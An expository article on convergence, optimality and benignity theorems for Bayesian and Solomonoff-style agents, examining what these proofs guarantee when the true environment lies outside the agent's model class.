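# Convergence and benignity proofs when the true environment is outside the model class

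## The assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about how its environment works, gives each one a weight, and updates the weights as it makes observations. Since the 1960s, mathematicians and computer scientists have proved theorems about idealized agents of this kind. Convergence theorems show that the agent's predictions approach the true probabilities. Optimality theorems concern how much reward the agent collects. Benignity theorems, a newer kind from AI safety, give conditions under which the agent stays harmless. Nearly all of these results assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right.

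The premise is almost certainly false for an agent that people could build and run. Such an agent is a small part of the world it has to predict, and it has no room for a complete and exact description of that world, let alone a long list of candidates. A proof that relies on the premise therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will predict well or avoid doing damage. The agent may still work well for reasons the proof never used, so showing that it would fail takes a separate argument.

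### Agents, environments and mixtures

The usual setting for these theorems is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes this setting in a very general form. At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's latest action. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands and the observations camera images, with a human supervisor giving the reward. The environment is then everything that determines the images and rewards the robot receives.

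By convention μ stands for the true environment, which the agent does not know. What the agent has is a model class M, the set of environments that it treats as possible. The members of M are its hypotheses, or world-models. Each hypothesis ν has a positive prior weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1. M may be infinite as long as it is countable, meaning that one could number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. Write ν(x) for the probability that ν gives to the observations and rewards in a history x, taking the actions in x as given. The Bayesian mixture ξ is the weighted average of the hypotheses:

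ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), where the sum runs over every ν in M.

The agent predicts with ξ. After the history x, each hypothesis has a new weight, its posterior weight:

w(ν | x) = w(ν) ν(x) / ξ(x).

A hypothesis therefore gains weight when it gave the data a higher probability than the mixture did. Suppose that M contains only two hypotheses, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads three times in four, with a weight of 1/2 each. Three heads in a row have a probability of 0.125 under the fair coin and about 0.42 under the biased one. After seeing them, the agent gives the biased coin a weight of about 0.77, and its mixture puts the chance of a fourth head at about 0.69, which is between the 0.5 and 0.75 that the two hypotheses give. A mixture's predictions can stay between those of its members until one member has nearly all the weight.

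Most of the theory scores predictions with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 for an outcome given probability 1/2 and infinite for an outcome given probability 0. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that this score is convenient because the losses on successive symbols add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. The KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

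### What realizability requires

Realizability is the assumption that μ is in M and that w(μ) is greater than zero. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) requires only that the true environment have some probability in the prior, which could be as small as one part in a billion. Membership in M means that some hypothesis gives exactly the same probabilities as μ after every history. Misspecification is the case where no hypothesis in M does.

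The condition on the weight matters when M is uncountable. Take a class that contains a coin of every possible bias between 0 and 1, with a smooth prior over the biases. The true coin is in the class, but each individual bias has zero weight. Laplace's rule, which predicts from the frequencies observed so far with a small correction, still converges on the right probability for the next toss whatever the bias is. The stronger kinds of convergence are impossible, though. Leike cites a proof by the mathematician Daniil Ryabko that no single predictor can arrive at correct beliefs about the whole infinite future for every bias.

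Game theorists call positive prior weight on the truth a "grain of truth." They use the phrase where the true environment includes other agents that are also learning, which makes the condition much harder to meet. If two Bayesian agents play against each other, each one's model class has to include the other's policy. But that policy depends on the other agent's model class, which has to include the first agent's policy, so the requirement is circular. Demski and Garrabrant observe that realizability may be unrealistic for a single learner but is usually at least consistent, whereas in games the assumption can contradict itself.

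Realizability also differs from computability, meaning that some program could calculate the world's probabilities. A computable world lies outside M if M contains only simpler programs. The definition also allows M to contain an environment that no program can calculate.

A good approximation to the truth does not satisfy the assumption either. Suppose that the true coin is fair and that the agent's only hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.51. Every prediction is off by one percentage point, which is accurate enough for most purposes. Yet realizability fails, and so does any guarantee that the agent's total error stays finite, because the squared error, summed over heads and tails, grows by 0.0002 with each toss and eventually exceeds any limit.

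### A limit on total error

The reason that so many proofs want the assumption is a one-line inequality. The mixture ξ(x) is a sum of terms, none of them negative. If μ is in M, one of the terms is w(μ)μ(x), and dropping all the others can only make the sum smaller. So for every history x,

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) μ(x).

This is the dominance inequality. The mixture gives every outcome at least a fixed fraction, w(μ), of the probability that the true environment μ gives it. If μ is not in the model class M, it has no prior weight w(μ), so the inequality does not apply and the argument cannot start.

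From here the computer scientist Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, derives a limit on error for pure prediction, in which the predictor watches a sequence of symbols without influencing it. Rearranging the inequality and taking logarithms gives

ln( μ(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ ln( 1 / w(μ) ).

The left-hand side is the extra log loss of ξ on x compared with μ. Its expectation under μ is a KL divergence, which equals the sum of the expected KL divergences at each time step. At each step, the squared difference between the true and predicted probabilities, summed over the possible next symbols, is at most the KL divergence at that step. The total expected squared prediction error is therefore at most ln(1/w(μ)), however long the sequence runs. Because this total stays finite over infinitely many steps, the errors must shrink toward zero.

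Because the limit depends on the logarithm of the prior weight, it stays fairly small even when the agent gives the truth very little weight. If that weight is 2^-100, which is less than one part in 10^30, the limit is 100 × ln 2, or about 69, for all time. Halving the weight again would add only 0.69. Hutter also uses the total to limit the number of errors above a given size. With this prior, the expected number of steps at which the predicted probability of a symbol is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 6,900. For errors of more than 0.01, it is at most about 690,000. The limit doesn't restrict when these errors happen, so an agent could predict almost perfectly for a very long time and make its large errors afterward.

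The argument is simpler when μ is deterministic and the agent always predicts the symbol it considers most likely. Leike explains that when the agent guesses wrong, the mixture had assigned the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so ξ(x)/μ(x) falls by at least half. This ratio starts at 1 and, by dominance, cannot drop below 2^-100, so the agent makes at most 100 wrong guesses in total.

The figure of 69 is an average over the sequences that μ could produce, and the error on an unlucky sequence can be larger. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) proves a bound for individual sequences. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total KL error is at most e × ln(6/δ) × (ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w(μ))). For a prior weight of 2^-100 and 99% confidence, this is roughly 1,300, which is much more than 69 but still a constant.

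Hutter extends the result to decisions that do not affect what happens next, such as bets on the weather. Suppose each decision incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and let L be the expected total loss of an agent that knows μ. The expected total loss of an agent that decides by ξ exceeds L by at most 2D + 2√(LD), where D, the total KL divergence, is at most ln(1/w(μ)). If L is 10,000 and the prior weight is again 2^-100, the excess is at most about 1,800. Hutter states explicitly that the proof requires bounded losses, decisions that do not affect the environment, and a μ that belongs to M.

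### Merging, and what it leaves out

An agent that plans needs good probabilities for consequences that may be far in the future, not just for the next symbol. The standard tool for this is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents it as a result about two people who hold different priors and watch the same stream of data. Here, the mixture ξ and the truth μ take the place of the two people. The theorem's one condition is absolute continuity, which means that every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ξ. If this holds, then with probability 1 the two merge, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities, taken over all events in the entire future, shrinks to zero.

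Dominance implies absolute continuity, so realizability is enough for merging. Merging covers all events, including claims that no finite amount of data can settle. Leike uses the old philosophical example of the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If the world produces only black ravens, the mixture's probability for this hypothesis approaches 1, although the agent has only ever seen finitely many birds. Neither the merging theorem nor Hutter's limit bounds how long convergence takes, and only Hutter's limit caps the total error along the way.

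Once the agent acts, its data depend on its policy, so merging applies only to the histories which that policy generates. This convergence is called on-policy because it concerns only the actions the agent takes. Off-policy questions, about actions it does not take, remain open. Leike shows that the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy, meaning the future reward it can expect from following that policy, converges to the correct figure, but no similar result holds for alternative policies.

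For example, suppose an agent chooses between two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever always gives 1 in the true environment and 0 in the agent's only other hypothesis. If the agent always pulls the left lever, both hypotheses predict its rewards perfectly, so the posterior weights never change and its estimate for the right lever stays wrong. Realizability holds here, so an agent can predict well and act badly even without misspecification. Safety proofs that build on merging inherit this limitation, which makes it relevant to BoMAI, a proposed agent that works in a sealed box and whose benignity proof assumes realizability.

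### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

One way to make sure that μ is in the model class is to include everything a computer could generate, as Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Suppose a universal computer, one that can run any program, is given a program made of random coin flips. Solomonoff's prior gives a sequence x the probability that the computer's output begins with x. A program of k bits has probability 2^-k, so short programs count for most. Leike notes that the prior can equivalently be defined as a Bayesian mixture in which each hypothesis has a weight proportional to 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program. The class also contains some defective hypotheses whose probabilities add up to less than 1, because a program may stop producing output. A prior weight of 2^-100 thus corresponds roughly to an environment with a 100-bit description, and the error limit is about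 0.69 per bit.

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, also chooses actions. It forms the same kind of mixture over all computable environments and follows the policy with the highest expected reward under that mixture. In any computable environment, its on-policy predictions merge with the true probabilities. This does not guarantee that it acts well, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that the existing optimality results for its actions all assume realizability.

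Leike considers it a weak assumption that the world is computable, arguing that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable and that a finite volume with finite energy can hold only finite information. Sterkenburg in effect replies that it is still an inductive assumption, and hard to evaluate. The dispute matters less for prediction than it might seem, because a bound on log loss relative to each hypothesis holds on every sequence, computable or not. If the true environment is a coin whose bias is an incomputable number, Solomonoff's prior does not merge with it in the Blackwell–Dubins sense. But Leike shows that the prior still predicts the coming tosses well on average, because the class contains coins with rational biases arbitrarily close to the true one.

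No program can compute Solomonoff's prior or AIXI. More generally, any predictor that learns every computable sequence must be incomputable. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for this. Suppose that some program predicts binary sequences and that its predictions converge to the correct bits on every computable sequence. We can then build a new sequence by running the program at each step and appending a bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. This procedure is itself a program, so the new sequence is computable, but the predictions never converge to its bits, which contradicts the assumption.

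A program can approximate Solomonoff's predictions with estimates that eventually converge to the right value, though there is no general way to calculate how close the current estimate is. Leike proves that AIXI can't be approximated even in this way, but that policies that fall short of the optimum by any fixed amount, however small, can be. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not, so none of them describes a world that contains another AIXI. Two AIXIs that interact therefore have no grain of truth about each other.

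Demski and Garrabrant see size as the central difficulty, because AIXI meets the assumption only by being far larger than the environment it has to learn. Running the approximation on a real machine does not solve this problem. Somebody has to decide when to stop refining an estimate and issue a prediction. Sterkenburg notes that if a program makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's recipe produces a computable sequence that that predictor will never learn to predict.

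## Why a tractable model class leaves the true environment out

A model class is tractable if an agent can compute with it in the time and memory a real machine could have. There are three arguments that no such class will contain the true environment. One concerns the agent's size, another uses a construction that defeats any given predictor, and the last applies when the environment contains other agents. Only the construction is a full proof, and it proves less than it may seem to.

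### An agent inside its own world

Demski and Garrabrant start from the fact that a real agent is a physical part of its world. An exact model of the world would therefore include an exact model of the agent, down to the memory that stores the model. That model of the agent would be as big as the agent, which leaves no room to model the rest of the world.

This argument has two gaps that keep it from being a proof. First, realizability requires only exact probabilities for the agent's observations and rewards, not a model of the world in every detail. If an agent in a sealed room observes nothing except tosses of a fair coin, a one-line hypothesis is exactly right, however large the universe outside is. Second, a description can be much shorter than the thing it describes. A few lines of code can print an endless sequence of digits, and a program can contain a complete description of itself.

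Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than the world could still know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, and lack only the power to work out their consequences. This is the most natural objection to the size argument, and it changes the problem from one of storage to one of computing time.

Suppose a hypothesis models every molecule in the atmosphere and so determines the exact probability of rain tomorrow. To predict with it, the agent must compute that probability before tomorrow. The agent also needs such probabilities to learn, because a hypothesis's posterior weight depends on the probability ν(x) it assigned to the data. If the calculation takes a century, the agent can't use the hypothesis or find out whether its weight should increase. The class may formally contain the true environment, but the agent can't carry out the updates that the convergence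 theorems describe.

The agent could instead assign probabilities to the possible results of the calculation. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty and explain that realizability still fails, now for the agent's beliefs about what its own hypotheses imply. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can assign probabilities to mathematical statements in a way that is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. A computable prior over mathematics therefore contains no fully correct hypothesis, and if the agent keeps updating it on newly proved theorems, the agent's beliefs can swing back and forth forever.

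The size argument still supports a strong presumption that a tractable model class leaves the true environment out. A city or a stock market does far more computing than any one machine inside it, so it would be surprising if a hypothesis that such a machine could run gave exactly the right probabilities for it. But the argument doesn't rule out a large world that looks simple in the agent's observations.

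### A sequence that defeats the predictor

In some situations an exact model is impossible, however large the agent is. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map the final route of a road still under construction, while the builders can see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Putnam's argument against computable predictors works the same way. Shane Legg developed this argument into a set of results about complexity.

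Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, applies this argument to programs that guess the next bit outright. The builder of the sequence makes each new bit the opposite of the program's guess, so the program is wrong at every step. The argument assumes only that the program always produces a guess and that flipping a bit is easy.

Someone who knows how a predictor works can build a sequence that defeats it by making each bit the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, a predictor might guess whichever bit has been more common so far, and guess 0 when there is a tie. It starts with a tie and guesses 0, so the builder makes the first bit 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0, which produces another tie. The resulting sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is a very simple pattern. Guessing randomly doesn't help the predictor much. The builder can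 simulate the predictor, estimate which bit it is less likely to guess, and choose that bit, which holds its success rate to about one half.

For a Bayesian agent, the construction shows directly that M doesn't contain the environment that produces this sequence. If M contained it with a prior weight of 2^-100, dominance would limit the agent to 100 wrong guesses. But the agent guesses wrong at every step, and any other positive weight leads to the same contradiction.

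Neth (2022) also argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that two computable approximations to Solomonoff's prior may fail the condition for merging, because every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different priors can exclude different sequences. If they fail it, at least one of them gives positive probability to an outcome in which the two move toward maximal disagreement as they receive the same evidence, by a theorem of Nielsen and Stewart that Neth cites.

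Legg's own results concern how complex a predictor has to be. Complexity, for both sequences and predictors, is again the length in bits of the shortest program. A program for the sequence that defeats a predictor consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to flip its guesses, so it is longer than the predictor by only a fixed number of bits. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that eventually learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n minus a constant. If it were simpler, the sequence that defeats it would be among those it was supposed to learn.

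Legg also shows that this limit is nearly exact by describing a predictor that succeeds with about n + 2 log₂ n bits. The designer builds in the number of programs of at most n bits that produce output forever. The predictor runs every program of up to n bits in parallel, waits until the built-in number of them have produced enough output, and copies one that agrees with the data so far. For n = 1,000, the predictor is very short, at about 1,021 bits plus a constant. But it has to run about 2^1001 other programs, and no general method can calculate the number the designer must supply.

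Even a single sequence can cause the problem. For every n, there is a computable sequence of complexity close to n that no predictor much simpler than n bits can learn. Legg allows unlimited time and data, but observes that the same reasoning works for complexity measures that count computing time. Suppose M contains every environment that a program can simulate in one second per step. A mixture over all of them takes longer than a second per step to compute, and the sequence that defeats it takes about as long as the mixture does. The excluded environment therefore needs roughly as much computing power as the agent has.

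The proof is sound, but it shows only that every computable agent leaves some environment out. The actual world need not be that environment. The weather, for example, does not simulate an agent in order to contradict its predictions. An agent can also predict well even when the truth is missing from its class. Legg gives the example of a predictor that always guesses 0, which eventually predicts perfectly on any sequence that is all zeros after some point, however complicated the beginning. The construction is a practical concern mainly where something in the world can simulate the agent and has a reason to contradict it, such as an opponent with a copy of its software.

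### Opponents as capable as the agent

Many environments contain other agents that learn and plan. Each of them chooses its actions by planning against its own class of hypotheses, which usually takes more computation than following any single policy in that class. So if all the agents use the same class, their actual behavior tends to fall outside it.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes the other follows a policy of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on." The best response to any prior over these policies is another policy of the same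 form, so both players have a grain of truth. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class and the players lose the grain of truth.

The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class that contains the best responses to its own members. Such a class would be valuable because, as the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993, if every player in a repeated game has a grain of truth and plays a best response to its beliefs, play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. But if the players try to predict each other by simulation, one simulates the other simulating the first, and neither program ever finishes. Gelb (2025) argues in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that if one agent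 has a perfect model of another, the second cannot have a perfect model of the first, because it would then have a perfect model of itself.

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid the regress. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. Given a program, an input and a number p, a reflective oracle answers whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. That program may itself consult the oracle, which seems to create a paradox. For example, a program could use the oracle to check whether its own output will be 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so either answer is wrong.

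The definition avoids the contradiction by letting the oracle answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. Here it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, the borderline case in which a random answer is allowed. The oracle may also randomize when a program might never halt.

With this oracle, an agent doesn't need to simulate its opponent. It asks the oracle about the opponent's program with different values of p to narrow down the probability of each action. The agent's own strategy is then a program that consults the oracle, so the opponent can ask the oracle about it in turn. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, prove that the class of all such strategies contains every computable strategy, a mixture that dominates the whole class, and the best responses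 to that mixture. This fully solves Kalai and Lehrer's problem. The 2016 paper focused on games whose rules the players don't know, and according to Wyeth and colleagues it did not fully state or prove the result for known games.

Earlier theorems had suggested that no such solution was possible. John Nachbar proved that, in many repeated games, no class can meet four conditions together:

- The players learn to predict each other.
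- The class is closed under simple changes to a strategy, such as renaming the actions.
- For every randomized strategy there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomized one gives more than some minimum probability.
- Every player has a nearly best response in the class.

Wyeth and colleagues show that their class fails the condition on deterministic strategies, so Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply. A result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young relies on adding small random real numbers to the payoffs. Players then almost never find two actions exactly equal in value, so they don't randomize and can't learn to predict each other without exploiting what they learn. Wyeth and colleagues' class is countable, which rules out adding arbitrary real numbers to the payoffs.

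None of this yields a tractable class. Leike and colleagues proved that one reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program can approximate it in the same open-ended way as Solomonoff's predictions. Their program searches through tables of possible answers, extending a table to more queries and finer probabilities as long as the table stays self-consistent. The first ten queries alone allow more than 10^30 possible tables. They also proved that no program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. If one could, a program could calculate the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite, and the oracle could not avoid the contradiction by randomizing its answer.

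An agent that stops the search in order to act is an ordinary computable agent, so Legg's construction applies to it, as it does to approximations to Solomonoff's prior. The theorems don't show that agents which stop early have a grain of truth about each other. There are many reflective oracles, and the proof needs all the players to consult the same one. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real agents, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. So the argument from other agents still applies to tractable classes, although reflective oracles are a counterexample to any general claim that agents cannot have exact beliefs about their equals.

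### An agent that has to predict its own actions

The same problem can arise with only one agent. AIXI treats its own actions as inputs from outside and predicts only the observations it receives in response. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant called joint AIXI, which uses Solomonoff's prior to predict actions and observations together as one sequence. This is a direct way to make the agent part of the world it models. But joint AIXI's planning makes its actions harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the history it helps to produce lies outside its model class.

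Wyeth and Hutter consider a very simple environment in which the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident of this rule, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of correct rewards falls to zero. AIXI's usual mixture contains the rule as a hypothesis, so by dominance the probability it assigns to the correct rewards always stays above a fixed positive number.

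Both the prediction and the proof fail here, but only for actions that an adversary has chosen. Wyeth and Hutter point out that joint AIXI's own policy may never produce such a sequence of actions, and they don't know whether the agent would behave well in reasonable environments. They also find a partial repair. Solomonoff's prior can give the possible next symbols probabilities that add up to less than 1. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1, it eventually learns any deterministic computable environment that keeps producing observations, whatever the actions are. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is still open. Wyeth and Hutter think that a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle resolves the problem neatly, though it still needs unlimited computing power.

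### Costly to evaluate but easy to learn about

All of this assumes that an agent must be able to evaluate its hypotheses. An agent cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself, a limit Gelb calls irreflexivity. Gelb's post quotes Vanessa Kosoy, whose research agenda gave rise to infra-Bayesianism, as saying that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity."

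A commenter on the post questions whether a learner needs to evaluate its hypotheses at all. Suppose an unknown function assigns a number to every network of points and lines. The learner's first hypothesis is that the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and its second is that the number is the size of the largest group with no connections between them. No known efficient method calculates either quantity for every large network. Yet the learner can decide between the hypotheses with one question, by asking for the number assigned to a network of n points in which every pair is connected. The answer is n under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second.

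The comment concludes that the difficulty of learning must depend on the class as a whole, and standard learning theory partly supports this. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains that the usual measure of learnability is statistical and leaves out computing time. A class that needs few examples can therefore still be intractable. The simplest way to find a hypothesis that fits the data is to check every hypothesis in the class, which takes too long when the class is very large.

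An agent can also identify the right hypothesis without being able to predict with it. After its one question, the learner knows the rule but still can't compute the number for most large networks. A Bayesian agent would need those numbers to make predictions, and it could update exactly only on questions as easy as this one. The example shows that an agent can learn something true about a world too complex for it to simulate, but not that the agent can carry out the calculations in the convergence proofs.

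A reply in the same thread accepts the comment's point but calls it mostly immaterial, because such cases are rare outside contrived examples. It argues that a class is very unlikely to have three properties at once: people can specify it in practice, an agent can feasibly learn it, and it contains an exact description of the real universe. "Specify" here means writing the learning algorithm without already knowing everything about the universe. Designers want a learning algorithm because there is so much they don't know or can't spell out by hand, so the class has to be extremely broad and mostly uninformative.

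A model class can easily have two of these three properties: it can be written down, an agent can learn it, and it contains the true environment. A class containing only the exact truth about the universe would need no learning, but nobody could write it down. The class of all programs can be specified in one line and contains the truth if the world is computable, but no agent can search it. A class of small statistical models is easy to specify and learn, but it almost certainly contains no exact description of anything as complicated as a city.

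This argument is a judgment of plausibility, and no theorem rules out a tractable class that happens to contain the true environment. It is still the best argument for expecting misspecification in practice, because it depends on neither an adversary nor a perfect copy of the agent. It is compatible with Kosoy's view that a rich and tractable prior probably exists, since a prior can be rich enough to be useful without containing the exact true environment.

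## What Bayesian prediction still guarantees without the assumption

A Bayesian predictor keeps one guarantee even when every hypothesis is wrong. The proof of the dominance inequality needs μ to be in M but never uses the fact that μ is true. The same inequality therefore holds for every hypothesis ν in M and every history x:

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) ν(x).

Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln ν(x) + ln( 1 / w(ν) ).

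The left-hand side is the mixture's total log loss on x, and −ln ν(x) is the total log loss of ν. The mixture's loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis ν by at most ln(1/w(ν)), however long the sequence runs. As Sterkenburg points out, this bound holds for each individual sequence. It involves no averaging and no assumption about where the data come from, so it applies even if an adversary chooses every symbol.

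### Hypotheses as experts

Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of each hypothesis as an expert who makes forecasts, and of its posterior weight as the agent's current trust in that expert. None of the experts has to be right about how the world works.

Suppose an expert starts with a weight of 1/1000 in a Bayesian mixture. Whenever it gives the actual outcome twice the probability that the mixture gave, its weight doubles. The weight can't exceed 1, so it can grow at most 1,000-fold. The expert's probability for the whole history is therefore at most 1,000 times the mixture's, and the mixture's total log loss exceeds the expert's by at most ln 1000, or about 6.9. With Solomonoff's prior, the experts include every computable predictor, and the extra loss is at most about 0.69 for each bit of the expert's program.

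Sterkenburg notes that a mixture's forecasts need not converge to the right answers even when one expert's do. Suppose the sequence is all zeros and two experts start with equal weights. Both give the first 0 a probability of 1. From step 2 on, expert A gives 0 a probability of 1 − 1/t at step t, which approaches 1. Expert B gives 0 a probability of 1 except at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it gives 0 a probability of 1/2. From just after one of these steps through the next, both experts lose exactly ln 2, so neither gains a lasting advantage. Just before each of these steps, B has about two thirds of the weight, so the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of only about 2/3. This keeps happening, at ever longer intervals, so the mixture's forecasts never converge. If A's total loss were finite, the mixture's would be too, and its loss at each step would have to shrink to zero.

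### What the limit is worth

The limit on loss is relative to the best hypothesis in the class, so how useful it is depends on how well that hypothesis predicts. Suppose the model class consists of 99 coins, with probabilities of heads from 0.01 to 0.99 and equal weights, and the sequence alternates between heads and tails. The best hypothesis is the fair coin, which loses 0.69 on every toss. Over a million tosses it loses about 693,000, and the mixture loses at most 4.6 more. An agent that always gave heads a probability of 1/2 would satisfy the guarantee, although a two-line program could predict the sequence perfectly.

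A slightly wrong hypothesis gives a much better result. In the earlier example of a fair coin and a single hypothesis of 0.51, the expected extra loss compared with the truth is only about 200 over a million tosses.

Putnam's sequence is the other extreme. Each of its bits is the one to which the mixture gives the lower probability, so the mixture loses at least 0.69 per bit. By the inequality, every hypothesis in M must then lose nearly as much on average in the long run, so the guarantee holds only because they all predict badly.

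### A pattern in half of the bits

The limit covers total loss but doesn't determine where in the sequence the losses fall. This matters when an agent could predict one part of its environment but not the rest. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies a sequence in which every even bit repeats the preceding odd bit, as in 00 11 00 00 11, while the odd bits can be anything. If the odd bits come from a fair coin, some computable environment describes the whole sequence and the usual convergence theorem applies. In the hard case, the odd bits follow no computable rule, not even a probabilistic one, so Solomonoff's class contains no true hypothesis, even though a child would soon learn to predict the even bits.

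One hypothesis in the class assigns probability 1/2 to each value of an odd bit and predicts that the next bit will repeat it, so it loses 0.69 per pair. In the long run, the mixture's average loss per pair is at most 0.69. But if the odd bits have some regularity that the mixture can partly exploit, it could lose 0.4 on each odd bit and still lose 0.29 on each even bit. The bound allows this, so it doesn't show that the mixture learns that even bits repeat odd ones.

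Lattimore and colleagues found that the answer depends on whether the prior's probabilities for the next symbol must add up to 1. Solomonoff's prior is a semimeasure, which means they can add up to less than 1. On some sequences with the repeated-bit pattern, its probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1.

The construction exploits the missing probability. For a given number n, it starts with an empty string and runs a program that approximates the prior from below. Whenever the approximation shows that one continuation has a probability above 2^-n, the construction adds the opposite bit. Each addition excludes at least 2^-n of probability, so the process must end. When it does, the two possible continuations have a combined probability of at most 2 × 2^-n. The string itself has a much higher probability, since a short program can produce it from n alone. Nearly all of that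 probability must therefore belong to programs that produce nothing further. The final sequence joins such strings for larger and larger n, with every bit written twice.

Convergence fails here, but an agent that guessed the likelier bit would still predict every even bit correctly from some point on. The probability of the correct even bit stays above some fixed positive number, while the probability of the wrong one goes to zero.

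Rescaling the prior's probabilities for the next bit being 0 or 1 so that they add up to 1 restores convergence. The result covers any program that reads the history and, in finite time, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If such a program makes infinitely many predictions on the actual sequence and all are correct, the rescaled prior's probability for the predicted bits converges to 1.

The proof concerns programs whose output breaks the pattern. The first wrong bit marks an end point, so each such program behaves like one that prints a finite string and halts. Along any infinite sequence, programs that print the beginning and then halt make up a share of the weight of all programs whose output starts that way, and this share shrinks to zero as the beginning gets longer. The probability of a wrong bit therefore also tends to zero. Lattimore and colleagues took the fact about shrinking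 shares from an unpublished result by four other mathematicians.

The paper left open how fast the errors shrink and whether the theorem extends to every rule whose program may run forever instead of abstaining. It also left open whether the theorem holds for noisy patterns, such as one where the even bit matches the odd bit nine times out of ten.

### How fast the errors shrink

*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, October 2026) answers much of the question about speed. The paper defines the error at a position as the rescaled probability of the wrong bit. When a k-bit program computes an entire sequence, the errors add up to at most about 0.69k. Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for a similar limit for partial patterns.

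The total error has no fixed limit, even for repeated bits. For infinitely many lengths N, some sequence of N bits with the pattern has a total error of at least a constant times log N / (log log N)². But for any given pattern, the total error is at most a constant times (log N)² (log log N)², so the average error per bit still goes to zero.

The squared errors, in contrast, have a finite sum for every computable pattern. The numbers 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on behave the same way, since their squares have a finite sum even though the numbers themselves do not. Infinitely many squared errors can have a finite sum only if they shrink to zero, so the result also proves, without the unpublished lemma, that the errors vanish.

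If a program of k bits can check the pattern, the limit on the squared errors is a constant times k⁴ × 4^k. For k = 100 this is about 10^68 times the constant, whereas the limit for a fully computable sequence is about 69. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether the exponential growth is necessary. The growth comes from their proof, which treats prediction as a game. One player gradually places probability on strings that break the pattern. The other places probability on strings that keep it, and tries to make the first player's share small along every sequence. Solomonoff's prior dominates the second player's winning strategy, but only by a factor of about 2^-k, because the strategy has to specify the pattern.

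The result is much better for classification, where a sequence alternates between inputs and labels. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of sorting movie files into color and black-and-white. The rule may be simple, but a realistic probability distribution over movies would be very complicated, and the standard limit on total error is large because it depends on the complexity of both. However, if a program of k bits computes the labels within some fixed computable time limit, the squared errors on the labels add up to at most a constant times k³ (log k)⁴ for any sequence of inputs. The constant depends on the time limit. For k = 100, with base-2 logarithms, the bound is about 2 billion times that constant.

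The time limit lets the second player list all of the roughly 2^k possible rules and play against them together. The strategy resembles the halving algorithm, a learning method that follows the majority of the rules still consistent with the data. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules drop out, so this can happen at most about k times. The loss then depends on a power of k instead of on 2^k.

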